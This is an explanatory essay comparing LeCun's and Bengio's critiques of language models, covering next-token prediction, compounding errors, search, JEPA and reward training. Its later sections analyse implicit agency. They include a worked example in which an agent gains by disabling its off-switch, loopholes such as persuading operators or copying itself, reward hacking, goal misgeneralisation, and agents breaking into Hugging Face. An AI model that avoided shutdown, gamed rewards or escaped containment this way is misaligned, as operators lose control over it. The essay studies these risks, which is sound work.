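# LeCun's and Bengio's critiques of language models: next-token prediction and learned agency

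## How a language model is built and trained, and what in it can be criticised

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes by making such predictions repeatedly. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton for research that LLMs build on, both argue that today's LLMs are the wrong basis for advanced AI. People often cite them together for that reason, but it is much less clear that they object to the same thing.

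LeCun, a professor at New York University, was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a Paris company that builds "world models", which predict what an action would lead to so that a system can choose what to do. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026), he said in June 2026 that building better language models is "kind of a slow way" forward and that much of Silicon Valley has become a monoculture.

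Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal and the scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on AI that is safe by design. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents his worry that systems trained first to imitate people and then rewarded for approved answers can end up pursuing goals that nobody chose.

LeCun's complaint is mostly about how the machine works and Bengio's about what training puts into it. But both men aim at "LLMs", and that word covers at least six things that an engineer can change more or less separately:

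1. The factorisation: how the system splits a text into steps, and in what order it generates them.
2. The output space: the units it emits, called tokens.
3. The network: the function that turns the text so far into probabilities, usually a transformer.
4. The pretraining loss and its data: the score that the first round of training improves, on text that people wrote.
5. Post-training: all the training after that.
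6. The surrounding software: the programs that draw tokens from the model, connect it to tools and let its outputs have effects.

### Factorisation, tokens and network

Write a text as a sequence of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$. The chain rule of probability gives

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{i=1}^{T}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

The autoregressive factorisation writes the probability of a text as the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. For the text "the cat sat", this is the probability of "the", times the probability of "cat" after "the", times the probability of "sat" after "the cat". To generate text, a program draws the first token, then draws each later token given all the tokens before it, until the text ends.

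The rule is an identity, so it holds for any distribution over sequences. As Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) explain in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, this means that for every such distribution, some next-token predictor produces the same texts with the same frequencies. For example, a good enough next-token predictor could match the distribution of proofs written by a mathematician who plans each whole proof in her head before writing it down. So pointing out that a model only predicts the next word is not, by itself, an argument against it.

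The identity doesn't account for how much computation a text takes to produce. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give the example of a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A program that can work in another order can produce such texts easily by picking two primes, multiplying them and then printing the sentence. A model that completes the sentence from left to right is given the product and must factor it, which becomes infeasible as the numbers grow. A critic can therefore claim that left-to-right generation makes some texts needlessly hard to produce, but not that it rules out any kind of text. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) also stresses that left to right is only one of the possible ways to factorise a text's probability. LeCun further complains that small errors compound as a model reads its own output.

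The choice of tokens is a separate decision. *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023) leaves it to the modeller, who may use characters, fragments of words or whole words. In each case the list of possible tokens is finite, so the network can give every token a probability. This works well for text but badly for camera footage, because nobody can list the possible next frames. LeCun's case for a different design relies on the fact that data from cameras and other sensors are messier and harder to predict than language.

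A transformer is a neural network that turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through "attention" layers, which let each position use information from all earlier positions. It then computes a score $h_j$ for every token $j$ in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, $e^{h_i}/\sum_j e^{h_j}$ for token $i$. Other networks can also compute these probabilities. The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) builds the same chain-rule model with a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and updates a memory of the earlier ones.

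This method predates the transformer, and Bengio helped develop it. In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2000), Bengio, Ducharme and Vincent described a small network that predicted each word from the few words before it, using the same product of conditional probabilities and the same softmax. On about 1.2 million words of English, it reached a perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among) of 265, compared with 348 for a strong method based on counting three-word sequences. In the acknowledgements, they thanked LeCun for useful discussions.

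Changing the network's design may not fix a fault that comes from how it is trained. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a transformer and Mamba, a newer, different design, on a simple path-finding puzzle. Both failed, and the researchers trace the failure to the training method. Bengio would also keep the networks. He told 80,000 Hours in an interview that his approach "only requires changing the training objective and the way the data is processed".

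### Pretraining: the loss and the data

Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters so that it gives high probability to the tokens that really came next in the training text. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss,

$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log q(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

averaged over the training documents, where $q$ is the model's probability. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum (with natural logarithms); if it gave the token 0.01, the token adds 4.6. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the total for a document is minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole document. As Cao and Vempala note, predicting the next token better and modelling whole documents better are therefore the same aim, as long as one ignores the cost of computing.

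During training, a language model sees the real text up to each point, which researchers call teacher forcing, whereas during generation it sees its own earlier output, as *How Generative Models Generate* (2026) explains. Bachmann and Nagarajan think the debate over next-token prediction often conflates the two. A model that predicts very well after real text may still make errors when it continues its own, and software that checks its work and backtracks may correct them. But teacher forcing can also fail to produce an accurate predictor in the first place, in which case such software will not help.

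A network trained on rainfall records with the same loss as a language model would learn nothing about human ambitions, so the data matter separately from the loss. People were pursuing goals when they wrote the pretraining text, and the patterns that the model reproduces reflect those goals, as Bengio argues in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a post of September 2026. The loss also does not distinguish true sentences from popular false ones, because the correct prediction at each step is whatever somebody wrote next.

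A model that has had only this training is called a base model. Given a question, it produces a likely continuation of the text, which may be an answer or more questions.

### Post-training

The simplest kind of post-training is fine-tuning on examples. Developers collect prompts and the answers they want, and train the model to give those answers high probability. The loss is the same as in pretraining, so the model still imitates text, but it now imitates a small set of chosen answers instead of whatever the pretraining data contained.

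Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the language model with a score instead of an example answer. In RL from human feedback, people read two answers and say which they prefer, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model is often a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a score, a modification that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score only approximates what people want. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two earlier projects in which annotators agreed with one another on only 68% and 72% of comparisons, and warns that a language model can learn to produce texts that the reward model overrates.

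Other rewards need no human judge. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code against tests, and award 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Bengio writes that a model trained this way learns to produce a private "chain of thought" before it answers, because doing so helps it get checkable problems right. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, is a well-known example. He separately lists "agentic training", in which the model earns reward for completing tasks that involve using software or dealing with people, so the score can depend on the effects of its outputs.

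Wherever the reward comes from, the usual objective has two terms:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before RL, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $r(x)$ is the reward for a complete output $x$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(x)/\pi_0(x))$ over outputs from $\pi_\theta$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as $\pi_\theta$ assigns more probability to texts that are unlikely under $\pi_0$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

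A little algebra finds the best possible model. Define

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $r(x)$ and putting the result into the objective gives $J=\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on the model in training, and it vanishes when $\pi_\theta=\pi^*$. The optimum therefore takes each output's old probability, multiplies it by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, and rescales.

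Suppose that a base model answers a question with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time, that B earns a reward of 1 and A earns 0, and that $\beta=0.25$. A keeps its weight of 0.9, and B's weight becomes $0.1\times e^{4}\approx 5.46$. Dividing by the total, 6.36, gives B a probability of about 0.86 and A about 0.14. The objective is then about 0.46, compared with 0.10 for the unchanged model and 0.42 for a model that always answers B. Always answering B scores lower because the added divergence penalty outweighs the added reward. With a stronger penalty, $\beta=1$, B's probability would rise only to about 0.23. With no penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring output, which Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse.

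They read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the old model as the prior, the exponential of the reward as the evidence, and the new model as the posterior. On this view, RL with a KL penalty updates a predictor on the information that some outputs are better than others, and they doubt that "reinforcement learning" is the right framework for it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) is more cautious. Explicit penalties often make little practical difference compared with stopping training early, and the formal result does not strictly cover early stopping. The formula also describes an optimum, which a real training run may not reach.

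The Bayesian reading also doesn't change the main fact of the example, which is that RL introduced a new criterion for choosing outputs. Before RL, B appeared 10% of the time because pretraining had made it that likely as a continuation of the question. Afterwards it appears 86% of the time because it earned reward. The model still writes from left to right, one token at a time, with the same factorisation, vocabulary and kind of network. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) points out that any autoregressive model can be described as an RL "policy" whose actions are tokens and whose states are the texts so far. That description fits a base model too, so the terminology doesn't settle how to interpret the change.

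### The software around the model

A trained model only turns text into probabilities. Ordinary software uses those probabilities to pick tokens, runs any commands that appear in the resulting text, and feeds the results back to the model as more text. The software may also generate many candidate answers and discard most of them, or check each step and go back when one fails. LeCun uses "pure LLM" to mean a model without any such search, so some of his criticism is about the lack of search in the software around the model.

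Critics can also fault how a model is contained. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun blamed the "leaky" sandboxes (closed environments for running programs) that should have contained them, as Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Bengio, writing about that summer's incidents, looked for the cause in how the models had been trained.

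### The repair test

Because these parts can vary separately, we can test whether LeCun's and Bengio's criticisms have the same target. The test is to fix what one critic objects to in a system, changing as little else as possible, and check whether the other's objection still applies. We then repeat the test with the critics swapped. If each fix also removes the other objection, both criticisms have the same target. If an objection survives, it has a separate target, whether or not it is a good objection.

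The A/B example is a small test of the method. The objection to left-to-right generation applies equally before and after reward training, while the objection to goals acquired through reward applies only afterwards. Someone who raises the second objection may, like Bengio, already have a separate objection to the base model, about imitation.

An alternative design seldom changes just one part of a language model. The kind of planner LeCun wants, built on a world model, differs from a chatbot in its outputs, its loss and its data. If an objection to the chatbot doesn't apply to the planner, one still has to work out which of those differences is responsible.

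## LeCun's arguments against autoregressive prediction

LeCun makes at least four arguments, which concern different parts of a language model, so the repair test has to be applied to each one separately. He thinks errors accumulate as a model writes. He also thinks a system needs to search over possible answers, which an LLM doesn't do on its own. He wants prediction to happen in an abstract representation instead of in words or pixels. Finally, he considers agents built on LLMs unsafe because they can't predict the effects of their actions.

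### Compounding errors

Think of all possible texts as a tree, with a branch for every token that could come next. Some paths through the tree are correct answers to a question. Suppose that each new token has a probability $e$ of taking the model onto a branch that contains no correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n.$$

With $e=0.01$, the probability of a correct answer is about 13% at 200 tokens and about 0.004% at 1,000. A lower error rate slows this decline but doesn't stop it. The probability halves about every 70 tokens at $e=0.01$ and about every 700 at $e=0.001$.

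LeCun made this argument in slides for a debate at New York University in March 2023, one of which was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", and in posts that year. In the Stanford blog post *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) credits LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* but does not point to a passage in it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) cite the slides in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, so March 2023 is the earliest well-supported date. The worry is older than LLMs. Bachmann and Nagarajan find versions of it in work from 2006 and 2010 on structured prediction and imitation learning.

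The algebra is correct, but Miranda lists three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. Independence matters less than it seems to. If $e_i$ is the chance that token $i$ ruins an answer that was still fine before it, the chain rule gives the probability of success as the product of all the $(1-e_i)$, even if errors are not independent. A constant error rate is harder to defend, because many tokens, such as the second half of a long word, carry almost no risk. If only 20 tokens in a 1,000-token answer were risky, at 1% each, the answer would be correct 82% of the time.

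The third assumption depends on what counts as an error. If $e$ includes every slip, such as a wrong digit in a rough calculation, the model may correct the slip a few lines later and can still reach a correct answer. If $e$ includes only tokens after which no correct answer is possible, the formula is true by definition, but a value of 0.01 taken from the rate of ordinary slips would be much too high for a model that often corrects itself.

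A chain with two states, on track and off track, shows how much recovery can change. Let the model leave the track with probability $e$ at each step and return with probability $r$. In the long run departures and returns balance, so the share of time on track, $\pi$, satisfies $\pi e=(1-\pi)r$, which gives

$$\pi=\frac{r}{e+r}.$$

With $e=0.01$ and $r=0.2$, this is about 95%, and the chain comes close to it within about 20 steps. After 1,000 steps, the probability that the model is on track is still about 95%, while the formula without recovery gives 0.004%.

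But the 95% is the chance of being on track at a given moment, and 0.00004 is the chance of never having gone off track. The first number is the useful one for an essay that wanders and comes back, or for a proof if the writer can delete false steps. An agent that wires money to the wrong account can't undo the transfer. LeCun's formula still holds for irreversible errors like this, with a smaller $e$. If each step carries a 0.001 chance of such an error, the chance of avoiding them all is 37% over 1,000 steps and about 0.00005 over 10,000, however quickly the agent recovers from its other errors.

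The model may recover from an error by correcting itself, or a separate program may check each step and send back those that fail. Miranda proposes plotting success against length for systems that use a strict checker, such as software that verifies formal proofs, and testing whether the two-state chain fits better than $(1-e)^n$. If it does, he argues, the relevant comparison is between autoregressive models with and without a checker, not between autoregressive models and alternatives.

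### What happens to errors in practice

Sinha and colleagues started from LeCun's assumptions and reached a nearly opposite conclusion. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, it can complete a task of length

$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

with success rate $s$. For $s=0.5$, a model that is right 99% of the time per step manages 69 steps, one at 99.9% manages 693, and one at 99.99% manages about 6,900. A test of single steps would show the whole improvement as less than one percentage point. The exponential that ruins long answers therefore also rewards small gains in accuracy very generously.

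They then measured whether accuracy per step stays constant. Their task needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn it gets one or more of the words and must look up their numbers and add them to a running total. Nearly all the models they tested were almost perfectly accurate on the first step. But with one word per turn and no written reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had the wrong total within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

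Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, which is worse than LeCun assumed. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers to control how many were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, which the researchers attributed to the length of the text. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did. They call this effect self-conditioning. A model trained to produce plausible continuations of text continues a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled long, error-free records almost perfectly, but planted errors still made them less accurate.

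Then they tested versions of Qwen3 that RL had trained to reason in writing before answering. These models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The researchers offer two explanations. RL may have shifted the models from continuing the text towards getting the task right, or the effect may come from the software, which removes the reasoning of earlier turns so that the model treats each turn afresh. Removing the earlier history also helped models without this training, so the second explanation probably accounts for some of the effect.

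Written reasoning also let models complete longer tasks in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 managed only a handful of additions without it, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. Both models write one token after another, so the improvement didn't come from a new factorisation. GPT-5, the best model in the 2025 comparison, reached 2,176 with a success rate of at least 80%. Under LeCun's assumptions, that implies about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

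### A failure that starts in training

In his argument about compounding errors, LeCun grants that the model predicts the next token well, but in Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding puzzle, the model never learns to do so.

The puzzle is a star with several arms, each a chain of numbered points leading out from a central point. The model receives the connections in shuffled order, the centre, and a goal at the tip of one arm, and has to write out the path from the centre to the goal. The only hard part is choosing the arm. One way is to trace back from the goal, since only one path leads from there to the centre. Training and test puzzles have the same shape and differ only in numbering and the order of the connections.

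After training on up to 200,000 examples, the models fitted the training data perfectly but did no better than chance on new puzzles. With $d$ arms, they were right about $1/d$ of the time, or 50% for two arms and 20% for five. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reports the same result even on stars with two arms of five points.

Bachmann and Nagarajan blame teacher forcing. Once the model has been shown the first point of the correct arm during training, it can find each later point by following the connection from the previous one, without knowing where the goal is. The model learns this shortcut quickly. After that, it can learn to choose an arm only from predicting the first point, which provides very little training signal because the network must perform a series of backward steps internally, and its guess doesn't improve until every step is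 correct. With ten candidate operations for each of five steps, it must search 100,000 combinations with almost no sign that it is getting closer.

They checked this account in several ways. When they placed a trained model at the start of a random arm, it followed that arm to the end almost every time, whether or not the goal was there. When they trained models to write the path backwards from the goal, even small ones learned the task. They also tried "teacherless" training, which replaces the true answer in the model's input with dummy tokens so that the model can't use the shortcut. This usually made the task too hard to learn, but on some of the easier stars the models learned to solve new puzzles.

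This supports LeCun's suspicion that next-token training can produce poor planners, but not his explanation, because the model goes wrong at the first choice, before errors can compound. A program that checks finished paths could still find the goal by trying one arm after another, but the model's choice of where to start would be no better than a random guess. It is uncertain how far the failure extends beyond the puzzle. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture, but have not tested, that the same mechanism leads models to write weak fiction, since a novelist has to settle the backstory before writing the conflict it will later resolve.

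### No search over answers

A person solving the star puzzle would look along the possible paths and pick the one that reaches the goal. LeCun thinks problem-solving in general works this way. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google in the journal *Daedalus*, he describes intelligent inference as classical AI understood it. One component proposes solutions, another checks them, and the system searches until it finds a good one. He says LLMs skip this search and produce an answer token by token, with no optimisation.

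LeCun limits this criticism to the "pure LLM". In some systems, a language model writes many candidate answers, and a second network rates them and picks the best. He accepts that these systems reason through search, though in a "very primitive form", and says that they are "no longer pure LLMs".

Limiting the complaint to pure LLMs narrows it a good deal. Suppose a coding tool generates ten versions of a patch with a language model, runs them all against a set of tests, and keeps one that passes. The tool searches, so LeCun's complaint doesn't cover it. But the language model inside it still has the same factorisation, loss and parameters. This part of the complaint is therefore about the surrounding software, which is the easiest part to change.

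LeCun also wants the search to take place in an abstract, continuous space, whereas the coding tool searches among sequences of tokens. In a continuous space, a program can calculate which small adjustment would improve a plan, while with tokens it has to write out alternatives and compare them. He also says people think in this kind of space. Meeting this demand would require a different kind of model, not just better software around the existing one.

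There is also a mathematical reply to the idea that a model without search can't look ahead. It concerns energy-based models, which LeCun has worked on for decades and still uses to interpret his newer designs. An energy-based model gives a score $R$ to a whole answer at once. In the version that Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, study, the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

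$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp R(x,y)}{\sum_{y'}\exp R(x,y')},$$

where the sum runs over every possible answer. That sum is the difficulty. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ answers of 100 tokens. An autoregressive model also has to make its probabilities add up to 1, but it does so over one vocabulary at a time, which takes only 5 million scores for the same answer. Miranda (2026), in *Why Energy-Based Models?*, compares this to paying a debt in instalments instead of all at once.

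Blondel and colleagues prove that each energy-based model of this kind has an autoregressive counterpart that gives every answer exactly the same probability, and vice versa. To convert one into the other, let $r(s,y)$ be the part of the total score that token $y$ earns when it follows the text $s$. The autoregressive model should then give that token the score

$$q(s,y)=r(s,y)+V(s\oplus y),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_j\exp q(s,j),$$

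where $s\oplus y$ is the text with the token added and $V$ measures how good the possible continuations are. (The token that ends the answer has no continuations, so its score is just $r$.) A next-token score can therefore include everything that might follow.

In a simple example, each answer has two letters, each A or B, and $\exp R$ is 7 for BA and 1 for each of AA, AB and BB. The total is 10, so the energy-based model picks BA 70% of the time. An autoregressive model chooses the first letter before the second. To match the energy-based model, it should choose B first with probability 0.8, because the values for BA and BB add up to 8. After B, it should choose A with probability 7/8, which gives BA a probability of $0.8\times 7/8 = 0.7$. The first choice favours B because BA has a high value, so it depends on a letter that the model has not yet written.

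Blondel and colleagues apply this to RL. When a model is trained on reward with a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by an exponential of its reward, which makes it an energy-based model. Post-training can therefore be seen as an attempt to compress a model that scores whole answers into one that generates them a token at a time.

The proof shows that writing left to right doesn't rule out planning. It is a weaker answer to LeCun, because it only shows that suitable functions exist, and a real network has to learn and compute them. Calculating $V$ exactly means working backwards from the end of every possible answer, which is as infeasible as calculating the original sum. In Cao and Vempala's prime-factor example, the ideal first digit depends on all possible factors, but finding it means factoring the number. LeCun's search can also be hard to compute.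 He says in the conversation that most interesting search problems are intractable, such as finding the shortest route through many cities.

The remaining disagreement is about when a system does the computation needed to find a good answer. Reward training does it in advance, and the network then applies what it has learned at each token. LeCun doubts that training can cover enough situations. He tells Manyika that developers have to train an LLM for all the situations it may meet, and that they will always miss a long tail of questions, on which a system that seemed brilliant suddenly looks stupid. Searching when a question is asked would let a system work out an answer to a problem unlike any in its training. How much this matters depends on how well networks generalise from their training, which the equivalence proof doesn't cover.

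### Predicting representations instead of data

LeCun's next argument is about predicting video and has little to do with generating text from left to right. The possible frames of a video, unlike tokens, can't be listed, and most of the detail in a frame is unpredictable. LeCun tells Manyika that cutting video into small squares and treating them like words "doesn't work that well".

LeCun points out that scientists deal with this by leaving things out. The ideal gas law predicts the pressure of a gas from its volume, temperature and amount, and ignores where each molecule is. Astronomers found it far easier to explain why some planets seem to move backwards once they thought of the Earth as another planet going round the Sun. LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is meant to make a network learn such descriptions itself. One part, the encoder, turns the input into a list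 of numbers, and another part predicts the numbers for whatever is missing. Training has to keep the encoder from "collapsing", or giving the same output for every input, which would make prediction trivially easy.

This argument targets the output space and the loss, and it applies mainly outside language. LeCun says that predicting every detail is "not too much of a problem" for text, and that he was surprised how well such a simple method worked there. The argument is therefore a much stronger objection to LLMs as a route to systems that understand the physical world than to LLMs as tools for writing or programming.

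Errors can also compound when a model predicts representations instead of text. To look several steps ahead, a world model predicts the next state, then uses that prediction as input to predict the one after. LeCun accepts that detailed predictions get harder over longer periods. He proposes a hierarchy in which higher levels drop more detail and so can predict further ahead.

In Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025), in *LLM-JEPA*, there is a more direct test of how much of a language model LeCun wants to replace. The researchers kept the transformer, the tokens and the next-token loss, and added one term:

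$$L_{\text{LLM-JEPA}}=L_{\text{next token}}+\lambda\,d\big(\mathrm{Pred}(\mathrm{Enc}(\text{Text})),\,\mathrm{Enc}(\text{Code})\big).$$

"Text" and "Code" are two versions of the same thing, for example a search pattern described in English and the same pattern in formal notation. $\mathrm{Enc}$ is the language model's internal summary of a passage, and $\mathrm{Pred}$ predicts the summary of the code from the summary of the text. $d$ measures how far the prediction is from the actual summary of the code, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight that distance gets. After training, the model still writes its answers one token at a time.

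On the search-pattern task, a small Llama model reached 57% accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning and 71% with the extra term. In the same kind of model trained from scratch on this data, the extra term raised accuracy from 54% to 61%. Other gains were small, such as a rise from 44.3% to 45.0% for a reasoning model on school mathematics problems. The researchers first chose the learning rate that worked best for ordinary fine-tuning, then tried 20 further combinations of settings for their own method, so a gain of less than a point is weak evidence that the method helps.

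They also tracked each part of the loss. Ordinary training did not reduce the distance between the summaries, and adding the new term did not make next-token prediction worse. Two models with nearly the same next-token loss differed by 19 percentage points in accuracy on the search patterns. Next-token loss is therefore an incomplete measure of what a model has learned. LeCun has made roughly the same argument about predicting pixels.

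This suggests that LeCun objects more to the training objective than to the network, since he was willing to keep nearly everything engineers mean by an LLM and change the objective. But LLM-JEPA addresses only some of his objections. It still writes without searching, and it doesn't predict the results of actions. It also doubles the computation needed for training, though skipping the extra term on most batches recovers much of that. And as *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) points out, it needs data that comes in natural pairs, which most text does not. Pu, Fan and Lian (2026) argue in *ER-JEPA* that bringing the summaries closer together doesn't always make predictions accurate or stable. They report better results on four datasets after adding a memory of earlier training pairs.

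### Agents that cannot foresee what they do

A system with a world model can predict the outcomes of possible actions and choose a sequence that will achieve its goal. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun treats the lack of this ability as a limit on what LLMs can do for science. Elsewhere he has raised it as a safety concern, because LLM agents act in the world without being able to predict the effects of their actions.

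An agent might be asked to free up space on a company's server. A planner of the kind LeCun wants would predict the state of the server after each possible deletion and rule out any that would destroy the only backups. An LLM agent writes a delete command because its training made that command a likely continuation. The result appears in the model's input only after software has run the command.

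LeCun's claim is too strong if it means that language models cannot predict the consequences of their actions at all. A language model can write "this folder holds the only backups" before it writes any command, and those words change the probabilities of what it writes next. Blondel and colleagues also show that a token's score can, in principle, reflect what comes after it. LeCun's stronger point is that the usual agent loop doesn't require the system to predict outcomes and compare them before a command runs, so whether the agent thinks ahead depends on habits it learned in training. Experiments are needed to measure how reliable those habits are, and the ones by Sinha and colleagues provide only indirect evidence. They found self-conditioning in agent tests such as a simulated household and an online shop, but self-conditioning is a failure to carry out steps correctly, which could also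 affect an agent with good foresight.

LeCun faults LLM agents for planning too little and proposes making them plan better, but foresight alone would not make an agent careful. He tells Manyika that when a system is unsure what an action will do, it should take the action and learn from the result, as babies do when they throw toys from a high chair. He is talking about curiosity and science, but an agent that followed the same rule on a live server could destroy a company's data. Even an agent that predicts perfectly will spare a company's backups only if its objective penalizes losing them. If its only objective is to free disk space, a good world model will help it find the largest files to delete, including the backups.

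## Bengio's arguments against agency learned from imitation and reward

Bengio worries more about objectives that nobody wrote than about badly written ones, such as an objective that leads a planner to delete the only backups to free disk space. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use the term "implicit agency" for goal-directed behaviour that a system's designers never specified and may not be able to detect from its outputs. They trace it to both pretraining and reward training.

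### What makes a system an agent

A year earlier, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, split agency into three components, each of which comes in degrees:

- Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances, because she can't move.
- Goal-directedness is the capacity to hold preferences about the environment and pursue them.
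- Intelligence covers knowledge, learning, memory and reasoning.

Bengio and his colleagues define goal-directedness as breaking a symmetry, which means that the system prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing, though a program built to lose could use the same knowledge of chess. A model that only fits data has no such preference, because the data determine its best answer. If it rains on half of the days that look like today, a classifier minimises the ordinary log loss by reporting a 50% chance of rain. Suppose its developers instead count errors on rainy days twice. If $p$ is the real chance of rain, the report $q$ that minimises $-2p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$ is $2p/(1+p)$, or 67% when $p=0.5$. By this definition the reweighted classifier has a preference, since its developers could just as easily have doubled the weight on dry days.

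That is a very weak sort of preference, since the classifier would output 67% whether or not anyone cancelled a picnic as a result. Bengio fears agency in a stronger sense, where a system chooses outputs for the effects they will have on the world.

Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs goals, intelligence and a way to act to be dangerous, so removing any one of the three would prevent most of the ways people could lose control of it. A system with goals and intelligence but no way to act can't carry out its plans, like a patient with locked-in syndrome. One that has goals and can act but knows very little will fail at any plan complicated enough to let it escape its operators. One that has knowledge and can act, but has no preference among outcomes, has no reason to harm anybody.

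This works if a component is completely absent, which is hard to achieve. A program confined to one computer can still influence the people who read its answers. Narrow systems might cooperate with others that have complementary skills. Someone can also give goals to a system that has none, by writing software that repeatedly queries it for what an agent would do to reach some goal and then carries out the answers. The researchers' design therefore restricts both affordances and goal-directedness, in case one restriction fails.

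### Goals learned by imitation

To predict a text well, a model has to pick up clues about who is writing and what that person wants. A letter from a tenant who hopes to delay an eviction continues differently from one by a tenant who hopes to leave early. When the model generates text, the same ability lets it write as the tenant would, to further the tenant's aim, even if the prompt never states that aim. Bengio and colleagues say the prompt evokes a human "persona", which may not be benevolent.

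Most people want to stay alive and keep their freedom, so these drives show up in the writing of people who otherwise have little in common. Bengio and his co-authors expect a model to absorb them along with grammar and reasoning. Many human personas would resist or deceive if they were an AI system whose operators were about to switch it off. Developers try to evoke a well-behaved persona instead, but they can't anticipate every context, and users have found prompts that undo their work.

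Bengio and colleagues doubt that a model that imitates people would be no more capable than people. The model learns from an enormous number of authors, and it can use software that searches far faster than a person can. Many copies can run in parallel and exchange information much more quickly than people can talk. A drive that is ordinary in a person could be dangerous in a system with these advantages.

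Imitation also makes a model less trustworthy. A model told to make only true statements may still make false ones, because some people in its training text lied or were mistaken after receiving such an instruction. As a remedy, Bengio proposes contextualization, which rewrites the training text to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true".

The argument from imitation shows that a model can write as an agent would, but not how often it does so without being asked or how long it sticks to a goal once it has started. Bengio and colleagues are suitably cautious in the 2026 paper, writing that pretraining "plausibly" leads to imitating human drives.

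### Goals learned from reward

Reinforcement learning can produce similar behaviour with no human example to copy. Suppose an agent earns one point a day for sorting files, and acts to maximise its total future points, with points losing 1% of their value for each day of delay. Each day, there is also a 1% chance that its operators will switch it off for good. Its expected total is

$$\frac{1}{1-0.99\times0.99}\approx 50.$$

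If the agent disabled the switch, its total would be $1/(1-0.99)=100$. Even if this took a whole day, during which it earned nothing, its total would be 99.

An agent that earned its points in another way, such as by curing diseases or selling shoes, would gain just as much from disabling the switch. Avoiding shutdown is therefore an instrumental goal, one that helps with almost any other goal. Bengio and his co-authors also list gaining power and improving one's own abilities as instrumental goals. Such goals are likely to cause conflict with people, because people control the switch and the resources.

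If the developers subtracted points for disabling the switch, the agent might instead persuade an operator to disable it, or copy itself to another computer, and the developers would have to foresee each of these loopholes. Finding them is a form of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a company whose lawyers find legal ways to avoid tax. In their extreme example, an AI system with the goal of making deadly diseases less common eliminates all life, which brings the number of cases to zero. They expect the problem to get worse as systems become more capable. A reward that tracks what people want under light optimisation can diverge from it under heavy optimisation, because a better search finds more of the cases where the two differ.

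A correct reward does not guarantee the right goal either. In an experiment they cite, researchers rewarded an agent in a video game only when it collected a coin, which was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to go there, which earned full reward in training, rather than to collect the coin.

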